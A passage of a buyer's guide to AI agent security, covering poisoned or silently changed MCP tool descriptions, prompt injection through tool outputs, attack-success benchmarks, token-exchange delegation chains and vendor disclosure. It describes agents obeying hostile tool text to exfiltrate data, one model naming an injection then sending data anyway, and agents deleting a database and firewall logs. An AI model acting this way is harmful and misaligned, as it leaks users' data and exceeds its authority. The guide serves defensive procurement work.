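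The same problem has a milder commercial version. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A mapping company that charges per lookup, for example, therefore has a reason to describe its tool in flattering terms. The agencies recommend a standard format for tool descriptions, without persuasive language.

The same agencies describe "squatting", in which somebody publishes a malicious tool under a name identical or similar to a legitimate tool's. MCP does not prevent duplicate names. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves may share a name. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name to tell the tools apart.

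A tool can also change after approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". Someone may rewrite the tool's description, move the service to another address, or alter the code without changing the description. The publisher may also be a victim, if an attacker has taken over its account or a component it relies on.

A tool's output can carry a prompt injection even when the tool itself is trustworthy. If members of the public can attach comments to a parcel record, the county's mapping tool will return whatever they wrote. Vetting the tool can't prevent this, because the hostile text is written after the vetting.

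### How often agents fall for it

Shaikh and Montaruli's test is the most useful for a buyer because they let the attacks run. They combined 12 frameworks, 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. In each trial, the agent had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and the researchers ran a separate server to receive any stolen data. The attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. Most were counted as successes because the agent had called the attacker's tool. The researchers' server received an actual secret in 12% of the successes, or about 3% of trials.

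The model mattered far more than the framework. The attack's success rate ranged from 0.4% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro, while nine of the 12 frameworks fell between 23% and 26%. None of the frameworks had a defence designed for this attack, though two did better by accident, one of them because it rejects duplicate tool names. A vendor who answers a question about poisoned tools by naming a well-known framework has therefore given the buyer very little evidence of protection. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

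One model, Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes wrote that the attack was a prompt injection and then sent the data anyway. A demonstration in which the agent identifies an attack is therefore incomplete until the buyer has checked what the agent did next.

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. It tested nine models against 25 types of attack in 3,375 trials, and the attacks had an average success rate of 64.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an attack success rate of 44.3%. In the other study, attacks on the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 1.5% of trials.

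Progress between versions might explain some of that gap, but the tests also measure different things. COPEX includes attacks that the model cannot resist, such as redirecting the connection to another server, and an AI judge scores 15 of its 25 attack types. Shaikh and Montaruli concentrated on hostile text that reaches the model. A careful model can help against malicious descriptions and outputs, but it can't do much about malicious server code that it never sees. A vendor could truthfully quote either study, so a buyer should ask which attacks a figure covers. Both studies also use fixed sets of scenarios, so an attacker who targets a particular product may succeed more often than either suggests.

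*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks through new and existing tools, using 32 test cases on eight older models. Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time through a newly added tool and 95.2% through an altered version of an existing one. The researchers suggest that agents check familiar tools less carefully, but the difference could also come from the wording, since the two groups of attacks used different disguises. In both cases, the agents usually finished the user's task too (between 92% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model), so a user who got the right result would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

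### What is on the servers

These benchmarks measure what happens when an agent encounters a malicious tool, but not how often agents encounter one. In August 2026, Kraishan took a census of the public MCP registry, covering 21,643 servers, and scanned the source code of 14,353 of them. The scanner found no openly poisoned descriptions. It looks for known patterns, so it would miss a well-disguised poisoned description, but crude poisoning of the kind in published demonstrations seems to be very rare in the registry.

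Ordinary weaknesses were much more common. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 6.8% of the scanned servers were open to the network without proper authentication. A project's popularity, measured by its stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, had almost no correlation with the number of problems it had.

More important for a buyer, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed their advertised description, packages or address, and 40.6% had done so at least once without changing any identifier. In 370 cases (4.2%), the service had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. Among servers that changed, at least half first did so on the day they appeared. Many of those early changes were probably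 corrections by a new publisher, so a long-established mapping tool may change less. The census undercounts changes because the registry does not record the tool descriptions that the model reads.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) examined servers that were live on the internet in July 2026. Its automated audit reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414 servers (11%), while the registry census reported none. The two studies used different methods on different servers, and neither rate should be applied to a tool that a county has chosen and contracted for. The live scan also found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, so a buyer who relies on a small publisher's server should ask what the agent does if that server disappears.

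### Is a vetted allowlist enough?

An allowlist is a list of approved tools, with everything else blocked. There is a good case that it is all the county needs. It reduces more than twenty thousand possible servers to perhaps a dozen whose publishers the county knows and can sue. It stops the clerk with the PDF converter and catches most look-alikes. Ordinary software can enforce it outside the agent. This has become easier since July because web requests under the new standard must carry the tool's name in a header that a gateway (a checkpoint between the agent and its tools) can read.

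Suppose the county approved its mapping tool in March, and at 2 am one night in June somebody changes the tool's description. The change adds an instruction for the model to include the applicant's full file with every lookup, supposedly to improve accuracy. The tool's name and address stay the same.

The agent's client may fetch the new description within minutes. In the specification's example, a client can treat a tool list as fresh for only five minutes. By the time the office opens, the model is reading the new text, and some models will follow it. The gateway finds the tool's name on the allowlist. The agent sends the applicants' phone numbers, floor plans and contractor details to an approved tool at an approved address and gets correct maps back. The log shows successful lookups, and if it doesn't record what the agent sent, an investigator may not find the cause even after an applicant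 complains.

The allowlist fails because it records the county's decision about a tool's name, and the tool has changed while its name has not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a stronger allowlist that covers versions as well as tools and that the organisation regularly verifies again. If the organisation verifies it every quarter, though, the June change could go unnoticed until September.

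Vetting tools one at a time misses harmful combinations, just as it does with permissions. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such combinations across 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. In one example, a tool blocks dangerous commands, but a second tool can write those commands to a file, which the first will then run. The researchers' software reported 27,123 problems, 31% of which involved combinations. Analysts tried to reproduce a sample of 150 reports and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved combinations. These figures don't measure how common the flaws are, but they are a reason to review the county's dozen tools as a set.

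### Defences and what they cost

Version pinning means approving one exact version of a tool and refusing any other. The software computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything it covers changes, and compares it with the approved one each time. If the mapping tool ran on a county machine, the fingerprint could cover the whole program. For a remote tool, it can cover the description, the expected inputs and the address, but not the code, which the publisher can change without the county knowing. Pinning would have caught the June change, but it would not catch a publisher who leaves the description alone and starts copying the data it already receives. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody approves them.

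Pinning goes with re-approval on change, which means that when a tool's description changes, the agent loses the tool until a person has looked at the new text. Kraishan counted 16,627 changes across 8,900 servers in at most eleven months, or just under two each. At that rate, a county with a dozen tools would have about two changes a month to review. A few servers that publish constantly inflate this average, and changes to tool descriptions, which the census couldn't capture, would add to it. Still, the review seems likely to take a county only an hour or two a month. A vendor offering 500 integrations would have more than eighty changes a month, and a buyer could reasonably ask who reads them. Delay may be a bigger problem than the workload, since a description that changes at 2 am on Saturday could leave the permit office without maps until Monday.

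Signed definitions let a client check who wrote a description and whether anyone has altered it. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists several proposals for adding signatures to MCP. They would help against look-alikes and tampering, but a signature doesn't show that a description is harmless. If the publisher made the June change, or lost control of its signing key, the new text would still have a valid signature. Signing also works only if both publishers and clients support it.

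Scanners search tool descriptions for suspicious text. Shaikh and Montaruli tested one that caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Birhan and colleagues used AI models to scan the user's request, tool definitions and tool results, and cut attack success by about half on eight types of attack. Their scanner read each definition only when the tool was first registered, so it would have missed the county's June change. A scanner is worth having if it runs again after every change, but it doesn't replace the other checks.

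The most thorough defence separates untrusted content from commands. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program before the agent handles outside data. Separate software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. For a permit, the program might be "look up the parcel, copy the zoning code into the form, stop". A hostile comment in the parcel record could corrupt the zoning field, but it couldn't add a step that sends an email. The drawback is that the program can't easily adapt to what the agent finds. If the record shows that the owner split the parcel last year, an ordinary agent would look up both halves, while a fixed program may have to stop and ask a clerk. The design also gives less protection against a poisoned tool description if the model reads the description before it writes the program.

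The county's IT staff could start with a cheaper measure, which is to let only a parcel number through the gateway to the mapping tool. The applicant's file would then not reach the tool, even if the June description contains a request for it. The changed text might still influence how the agent uses email, so the county needs the fingerprint as well.

### Questions to ask

The revealing answers below are for the permit agent. The vendor may need to ask its own suppliers for some of them.

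| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools can the agent reach today, and who runs each one? | "We integrate with over 500 apps." | "Seven. We run five, your own IT office runs one, and an outside company runs the mapping tool. Here is the export." |
| Who can add a tool? | "Administrators have full control." | "Your two administrators and our support team. Clerks can't. You can see every addition in the log." |
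| What does your approval of a tool cover? | "We vet all our partners." | "The publisher, the address and the exact description. We have never seen the mapping tool's code." |
| What happens if a description changes tonight? | "We monitor our integrations closely." | "The agent loses that tool until someone approves the new text. Change one word in a test tool and watch." |
| Whose credentials does each tool get? | "We use industry-standard authentication." | "The mapping tool has its own key, which can only read parcels. It never receives a clerk's token." |
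| What can the agent send to each tool? | "Your data is encrypted in transit." | "The gateway passes a parcel number to the mapping tool and rejects anything else. We have no such limit on the document tool yet." |
| What can the agent do after reading a tool's output? | "The model ignores malicious instructions." | "It can fill in the form and email the applicant. A hostile comment in a parcel record could affect that email, so a clerk approves it." |
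| How often does this product obey a poisoned tool? | "Our model leads the safety benchmarks." | "Twice in 45 published scenarios, with the model you would be using. We haven't tested attacks written for our product." |
| Have you reviewed the tools together? | "Each tool passed a security review." | "Yes. The document tool can save a file that the email tool can send, so we block attachments to new addresses." |

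## Delegation chains and the companies behind the agent

An agent with sensible permissions and well-checked tools can still pay an invoice that no authorized person approved. To find out whether this could happen, a buyer has to trace the authority for a payment back to a person.

Suppose a bank buys an agent for its back office. A clerk who is allowed to pay suppliers up to $5,000 types "Pay the Hartley invoice". The office agent finds the invoice in the mail and hands the job to a payments agent, which calls the bank's payment tool. The payments agent is a sub-agent because it takes work from another agent. The clerk, the two agents and the tool form a delegation chain. The companies behind the product form a supplier chain. The two chains are easy to confuse because the payment tool is part of the delegation chain, while the company that makes it is part of the supplier chain.

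| | Delegation chain | Supplier chain |
|---|---|---|
| What passes along it | Authority to act | Software and services |
| Links in this example | Clerk, office agent, payments agent, payment tool | Vendor, model provider, cloud host, tool makers |
| When it changes | With every request | When a company changes its suppliers |
| Where the bank can see it | Tokens and logs | Contracts and component lists |

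A buyer who asks a vendor to list its subcontractors learns only about the supplier chain. Two banks could buy this agent and receive identical, accurate lists but have different spending controls. At one, the clerk's $5,000 limit applies to whatever the agent pays. At the other, the payments agent has its own account with a $50,000 limit, and any clerk can spend that much by asking.

### Whose login the agent uses

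An agent can use a clerk's login, its own account, or a token that names both the agent and the clerk. A token is a piece of data that a login service issues and other systems accept in place of a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) sets out a standard for swapping one token for another. The standard extends OAuth, the usual way for one program to use another on a person's behalf. The paper calls using the clerk's login "impersonation", because the receiving system can't tell the agent from the clerk. In "delegation", the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows whom it represents.

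The Hartley invoice turns out to be for $8,200, which is more than the clerk may pay.

| Arrangement | What happens to the $8,200 payment | What the payment log shows when a payment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the clerk's login | The payment system refuses it | Clerk 417 paid Hartley |
| The payments agent uses its own account | It goes through, because the agent's limit is $50,000 | The payments agent paid Hartley |
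| The token names the clerk and the agent | The payment system refuses it, provided it looks up the clerk's limit | The payments agent paid Hartley for clerk 417, after a request from the office agent |

Borrowing the clerk's login keeps the clerk's limits in place without anybody having to rebuild them, and with an old payment system it may be the only option. But unless somebody narrows the login first, the agent can also do everything else the clerk can do. The log also shows the clerk making payments that the clerk may never have seen. The login service may also record that an agent was involved, though the standard doesn't require it to. An investigator would then have to match the two logs by time.

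Giving the agent its own account keeps its actions separate from other users' in the records, and suits work that no particular person requests, such as a nightly report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and keys, and denying access to any agent missing from a trusted register. This shows which agent acted, but the bank also needs to know who it acted for. Some software might add the clerk's name to the payment as a comment, which helps, but the agent's own software writes the comment, so a fault or an attack could put any name there. A login service normally signs its tokens, so other systems can detect whether the name in a token has been changed.

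The token that names both is the best of these arrangements for work that a person requests. It still depends on the payment system, because the token may grant only the right to "make payments", with no amount specified. The payment system can use the clerk's name to look up the $5,000 limit, but only if someone has programmed it to.

### How a token exchange works

In the bank's case, an exchange that keeps both names could go like this:

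1. The clerk signs in. The login service issues a token that names the clerk as the person represented and the office agent as the current actor. For one hour, the office agent can use it to read invoices and request payments.
2. The office agent finds the Hartley invoice and sends the job to the payments agent, along with the token.
3. The payments agent sends the login service two tokens, the one it received and one that proves its own identity. It requests a new token for the payment system.
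4. The login service checks both and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a field that names who may.
5. The new token names the clerk, the payments agent as current actor and the office agent as an earlier one. It works only at the payment system and expires after a minute.
6. The payment system checks the token, looks up the clerk's limit, and pays or refuses.

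Each agent gets only some of the clerk's rights. The office agent reads mail from strangers, so its token doesn't let it pay anyone, and the payments agent's token doesn't let it open invoices.

The standard permits all of this but requires little of it. The second token in step 3 is optional, and Jones and colleagues point out that without it the result is impersonation. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its product supports token exchange even if every log entry names only the clerk.

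Narrowing is also optional, and a careless request can widen an agent's rights. Under the standard, asking for several rights at several systems in one request means asking for every right at every system. Suppose an agent needs to read invoices in the archive and write payments in the payment system. If it requests "read" and "write" for both systems at once, it asks for four rights instead of two, and one of the extra rights would let it alter invoices. Making two separate requests avoids the problem.

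The names of earlier actors are also only for information. A system that receives the token must base its decision only on the clerk, the current actor and the token's main terms. If the bank wants to block payments that began with the office agent, it can't do so at the payment system without departing from the standard. It has to block them in step 4, when the login service decides whether to issue the token.

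### Expiry and revocation

Exchanging a token does not cancel the old one or link the new one to it. If the bank later cancels the clerk's first token, the tokens that agents obtained with it may keep working. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable to cancel those later tokens too, but they leave this to each implementation.

The delay between dismissing an employee and ending their agents' access can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose every token lasts an hour, and the login service checks only that the old token is still valid before it issues a new one. The clerk signs in at 9:00 and the bank dismisses them at 9:05. An agent exchanges the first token at 9:59, and another agent exchanges the second at 10:58. The third token works until 11:58, nearly three hours after the clerk lost the job. If no token may outlast the first, access ends at 10:00. If the login service also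 checks at each exchange whether the clerk still works there, it refuses the exchange at 9:59.

Overnight work makes this harder. A refresh token lets a program obtain new tokens when the user is no longer there. Jones and colleagues write that login services don't typically issue one in a token exchange, but can when a program has to keep working without the user. An agent that reconciles accounts at 2 am is such a program. The bank should know which refresh tokens exist and who cancels them when a clerk leaves.

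The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that agents should not start unapproved delegations unless each has an expiry timer and a record of who granted what to whom. They warn that agents may create sub-agents and long delegation chains that operators can't always see.

### Standards for agent identity

Token exchange predates the current generation of AI agents, and vendors can apply it to them in different ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that the existing specifications provide the building blocks but no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different types of token, or to classify the actor, for example as an AI agent or an ordinary program. McGuinness proposed a common format in April 2026, but it was an individual's draft rather than an agreed standard and was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

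A buyer in late 2026 therefore shouldn't assume that two products that both "use OAuth" will record a delegation in the same way. The record of the chain is most likely to become incomplete where one company's product hands work to another's. For example, the payments agent might send a token with all three names to a payment system that reads only the first. The bank can check by making one small test payment and reading the entry it leaves in every system along the way.

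### The confused deputy

The procurement agent that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe was a confused deputy, like the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. The attacker only had to send the procurement agent carefully worded requests, and it used its own rights to carry them out. The agencies give a simpler example of excessive rights, an email assistant that can write to any inbox, which an employee could use to alter a colleague's mail.

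In the procurement case, other agents had also come to rely on the agent's outputs. If one of them did the bookkeeping and treated "approved by procurement" as sufficient proof, it would enter the false payment in the accounts, and a person comparing the two systems would find they matched.

A token naming the requester would have reduced the damage. If a clerk had been using the agent when the attacker struck, the payment system could have applied the clerk's $5,000 limit. If no one had been using it, the system could have refused the payment. But if the user had been a purchasing manager with authority to approve $100,000, the token would have named the manager, the payment would have gone through, and the log would have shown the manager's name next to a fraudulent payment they knew nothing about.

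A delegation record shows which manager gave the agent authority, but not whether the manager wanted a particular payment. To find that out, an investigator also needs the manager's original request and whatever the agent read before it paid. If the log lists only the agent's own account, the investigator has no person to suspect. A token that identifies both the agent and the manager gives the investigator a name, but without a record of the request, it may be the wrong person's.

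### When somebody steals the tokens

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any program that presents them. A vendor whose product connects to hundreds of customers may hold tokens for all of them, so a thief who breaks into the vendor may not need to break into the customers.

In June 2026, hackers breached Klue, a company whose software connects to its customers' sales systems. According to Risky Bulletin's *Klue breach impacts security firms*, they got in with an old credential for an integration service, stole the tokens that customers had used to connect Klue to Salesforce and other services, and used them to download the customers' Salesforce data. Eight companies, five of them security firms, had confirmed related breaches when the bulletin appeared. Staff at Huntress, one of the security firms, received extortion emails on 16 June, according to Nudge Security. Klue cancelled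 the affected tokens and disabled the integrations.

The downloads set off alerts at Huntress and ReliaQuest, another security company, and both notified Klue. A hospital or a county government is less likely to have anyone watching downloads that closely.

The thieves who stole tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat product, in 2025 were harder to spot. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says their traffic resembled legitimate Salesforce activity. Anomali's *Salesloft Drift breach recap* says Salesloft had already cut every connection between Drift and Salesforce when the two companies, Salesloft and Salesforce, notified Cloudflare, an affected customer, on 23 August. This closed that route, but Cloudflare couldn't start looking for what the thieves had taken until it knew about the breach. It disabled its Drift account and cancelled the product's credentials two days later.

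Some protections take little effort. Login services can check which program is asking to exchange a token. Without that check, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token may be able to exchange it for others. The bank can keep tokens short-lived and limit what each one permits. It should also be able to cancel the vendor's tokens itself, without waiting for the vendor.

Other software that a vendor uses can also expose its customers. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the agents got in through third-party software for functions such as sales and HR, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a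 limited set of systems, but said the agents never reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's own software seems to have held up better than the third-party tools. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days attacking that software directly, failed, and only then turned to the tools. The systems Cathedral reached held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. A bank that asked which subcontractors help run Claude might not have learned about the sales tool that held its employees' names.

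Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke some rules of the testing programme. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Chowdhary notes that the software makers and the flaws remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether stolen tokens were involved. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, called connected third-party apps a huge problem for everyone.

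### Which model is underneath

Subcontractor lists can also omit an agent's most important component, the model it runs on. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, often without a contract or payment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the US House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that a company can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

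Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. If a buyer asked either company to list its Chinese subcontractors, the company might truthfully answer that it has none.

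How much this matters depends on what the buyer fears. The two committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers. They also warn that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, which is hard for a buyer to check. The report is partly a case for building American alternatives, so the companies' statements to investigators are firmer evidence than the chairmen's warnings. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, which is useful information for any buyer whose regulator might object to a model.

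Buyers have good reason to ask which model an agent uses, wherever that model comes from. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests showed how much an agent's resistance to poisoned tools depends on its model. Customers may not be able to tell from a product's name which model they are getting. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude when it deleted PocketOS's database. Yet according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Cursor's owner, Anysphere, is one of three companies the House report presents as users of Chinese models.

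The report recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product, and a standard for documenting where models come from. Until vendors have to supply a bill of materials, a buyer should ask for both the model's original name and the vendor's name for it. A vendor that bought its model from another company may have to find out the original name.

### Is whoever launched the agent responsible?

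A bank could avoid much of this work with a simple rule that whoever launches an agent is responsible for what it does. The rule gives every action an owner, discourages staff from starting jobs they don't intend to check, and stops people from blaming the software. Managers are already responsible for work they delegate to people. When a clerk asks for one payment, sees the amount and the account number, and confirms both, the rule gives the right result.

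The rule works less well when nobody launched the agent. Many business agents start when an email arrives, so the person who set the agent off may be a stranger. The administrator who wrote the trigger may have done so a year ago and since left the bank. The rule would then pick out either an outsider or a former employee.

Even when a clerk started the job, the clerk may not have been able to prevent the mistake. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe several agents that approve payments or update records together. One plans, one retrieves information and one acts. When the result is wrong, scattered logs and hard-to-follow reasoning make it difficult to determine which part or design choice caused the error.

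Suppose the Hartley invoice was for $4,000, and a hidden instruction in it replaced the supplier's bank account with a thief's. The clerk asked for a proper payment within the limit. The clerk had a fair chance to catch the change if the confirmation screen showed the new account number beside the old one, but not if it showed only "Pay Hartley $4,000?" Blaming the clerk in that second case would punish someone for missing what the software hid. The person who approved that screen, or who let the agent pay into a new account without a further check, had more control over the outcome than the clerk did.

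When responsibility is divided, everyone involved can blame someone else. The AI Agent Index found that control is often divided between several companies too. The Government of Canada's approach of naming one accountable owner for each agent is a reasonable response. Inside the bank, the clerk would answer for the request and for anything the screen clearly showed, and the owner would answer for the agent's limits, triggers and hand-offs. The bank answers to its customers and its regulator in every case.

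That division works only if the records show who asked for a payment, which agents handled it and what they read. Without those records, the owner will probably blame the clerk, because the clerk's name is the easiest to find.

### Questions to ask

The revealing answers below are for the bank's office agent.

| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whose names does the payment system record? | "Every action is fully auditable." | "The clerk's and the payments agent's. Here is the entry from your test payment. Your old invoice archive records only the agent." |
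| What happens if a clerk with a $5,000 limit asks for an $8,200 payment? | "The agent respects your existing permissions." | "The payment system looks up the clerk's limit and refuses. Try it during the trial." |
| Which agents can this one hand work to, and can it create new ones? | "Our agents collaborate seamlessly." | "Only the payments agent. It can also create temporary helpers that read invoices, and those can't pay anyone." |
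| If we disable a clerk at noon, when does the last token stop working? | "We revoke access immediately." | "12:01 for payments and 1 pm for invoices. The overnight job has a refresh token that you must cancel separately." |
| On whose authority does the agent run when an email starts it? | "It's fully automated." | "The manager who owns the rule. If that manager's account closes, the rule stops." |
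| Can we see what led to a payment? | "We keep detailed logs." | "Yes, for 90 days. You get the clerk's request, the invoice text and each hand-off. We don't record what the helpers discarded." |
| What could a thief do with the tokens you hold for us? | "We take security very seriously." | "Read your invoices from anywhere until you cancel the token. You can do that yourself, and here is the button." |
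| Which model does the work, and what was it built from? | "We use our own proprietary AI." | "Our model is an adapted version of Qwen, which we run on servers in Ohio. A second company's model writes the summaries." |
| Which other companies' software holds information about us? | "Our list of subcontractors is online." | "That list covers the product. Our sales software isn't on it, and it holds your staff's names and your contract." |

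## What counts as an answer from a vendor

Suppose a public pension fund is buying an agent to handle the roughly 2,000 letters its members send each month. The agent reads each letter, updates the member's address or phone number and drafts a reply. The fund worries that a thief could use a letter to redirect a member's pension, so it asks the vendor whether the agent can change the bank account a pension is paid into. The vendor could give four kinds of answer.

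A vendor statement is a written answer that rests on the vendor's word, such as "No, it only updates contact details." A certificate is an outside auditor's report or certification against a published standard, such as one showing that the vendor reviews its own employees' access every quarter. A configuration record is an export from the running system showing its actual permissions, tools, versions or logs. Here, it might show that the agent has a role called "edit member record", which lets it change the bank account. A buyer's test is a trial of the configured product that the buyer runs or specifies. The fund could sign in with the agent's credentials and try to change a made-up member's bank account.

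In this example, the vendor's statement is honest but wrong. The vendor designed the agent to update contact details and didn't know that the fund's pension system has no narrower role. The certificate is accurate but concerns the vendor's employees.

| Kind of answer | Execution permissions | Tools | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | What the vendor designed the agent to do, but not what the fund's settings allow | Which tools the vendor meant to connect | How one agent is supposed to hand work to another |
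| Certificate | Whether the vendor controls access to its own systems, but not what the agent can do in the fund's | Whether the vendor has a routine for checking its suppliers | Whether the vendor keeps and reviews logs, but not whose names they contain |
| Configuration record | The rights the agent has on the day of the export, but not any passwords it could find | Which tools are connected and how they describe themselves, but not how the model reacts to them | Which account each agent uses and which names the log records, but not what those people wanted |
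| Buyer's test | Whether the pension system refuses a particular action | How often the agent obeyed hostile text in the trials, but not how it reacts to text nobody tried | Whether a clerk's access really ends when the fund disables the account |

Vendor statements are still worth collecting. Often only the vendor knows which model the agent uses, and a written answer that turns out to be false is useful in a dispute. But a configuration record is usually more useful for the effort involved, because exporting it may take only minutes and it leaves less room for interpretation.

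The fund should check where the export comes from. A vendor might export from its demonstration system, or from an administration page that omits rights granted inside the pension system. The fund's own IT staff can avoid both problems by exporting the agent's role from the pension system themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, so asking for every record of one address change will probably be more useful than asking for a month of logs.

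### What vendors write on a form

Most buyers start with a questionnaire, which vendors answer in their own words. More than 300 public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions published by the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation.

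| Topic | How the 39 FactSheets scored | An answer of little use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | 16 got the top score | Results "totally depend on the use case" |
| Training data | 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one | "collected with proprietary methods" |
| Testing and performance | 21 gave no results, and no answer about performance got the top score | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" |
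| Governance | Most got the lowest score | Processes are still "in progress" |

Of the 21 FactSheets without performance results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not compare two products or repeat a test. When asked about performance, one vendor said its product cut the time it takes to write reports by 70 to 90 percent. That might justify buying the product, but an agency would still not know how often the reports are wrong.

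The interviews suggest several reasons for the vague answers. Vendors expect anything they send to a government to become public. One said "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act, and worried that competitors would read what it sent. Another regarded its methods as its competitive edge. Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data that company trained it on. Vendors also use the FactSheet as advertising, because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Some officials seem happy with vague answers. A city finance specialist said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solves the problem.

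A private bank can reduce a vendor's fear of publicity by signing a confidentiality agreement. A public pension fund often can't promise secrecy, but it can ask about its own installation. For example, a list of the agent's access rights in the fund's pension system would tell a competitor very little about how the vendor built the product.

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through a "mandatory human review process". An official could then ask who reviews the decisions, how long they spend on each and how often they reject one. One official said that a vendor had answered candidly, though imperfectly, because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone, and suggest combining them with independent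 audits, pilots and tests.

That advice seems right, though the evidence that the conversations help is weaker than the evidence that the gaps exist. The evidence for the conversations comes from interviews, and nobody measured whether agencies that had more of these conversations made better purchases. The vendors had also chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so vendors in general may be less forthcoming.

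A follow-up question works best if it leads to a claim that could turn out to be false. The pension fund can test "the agent's account cannot write to the bank account field", but not "our agent is secure". Cotra (2026) makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worrying that people are discussing how to audit the safety of the companies developing the most advanced AI before those companies have made standardised claims that anyone can check.

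### What vendors publish about their agents

Before sending any questions, a buyer can check what the vendor has already published. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Of the 240 entries about safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty. For enterprise agents, the kind a pension fund would probably buy, 66% of these safety, evaluation and social impact entries were empty.

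The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop control even though they can run on their own: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use. Staff may hesitate to use such a control when only one agent is causing problems.

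Documents about the model can give buyers false assurance about the agent. AI developers often publish a system card, which reports how they tested a model and what they found. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, which the company that trained the model may never see. The pension fund could read the model's whole system card without learning whether the agent can edit bank accounts. Only four agents in the index had a system card covering the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

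Staufer and colleagues used only public information for the AI Agent Index, so an empty entry doesn't prove that the vendor has nothing to report. HubSpot, for example, may have a way to stop its agents that it explains only to customers. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index's *Further Details* page describes the results as a snapshot from 31 December 2025, and many of the products have probably changed since. A buyer can use the empty entries as a list of things to ask the vendor about.

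### What auditors examine

Agent vendors document security certificates more often than safety policies. Staufer and colleagues found no compliance standards for five of the 30 agents they reviewed and no AI safety framework for ten. Buyers are likely to receive SOC 2 reports, which cover a company's handling of customer data, and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover its management of AI.

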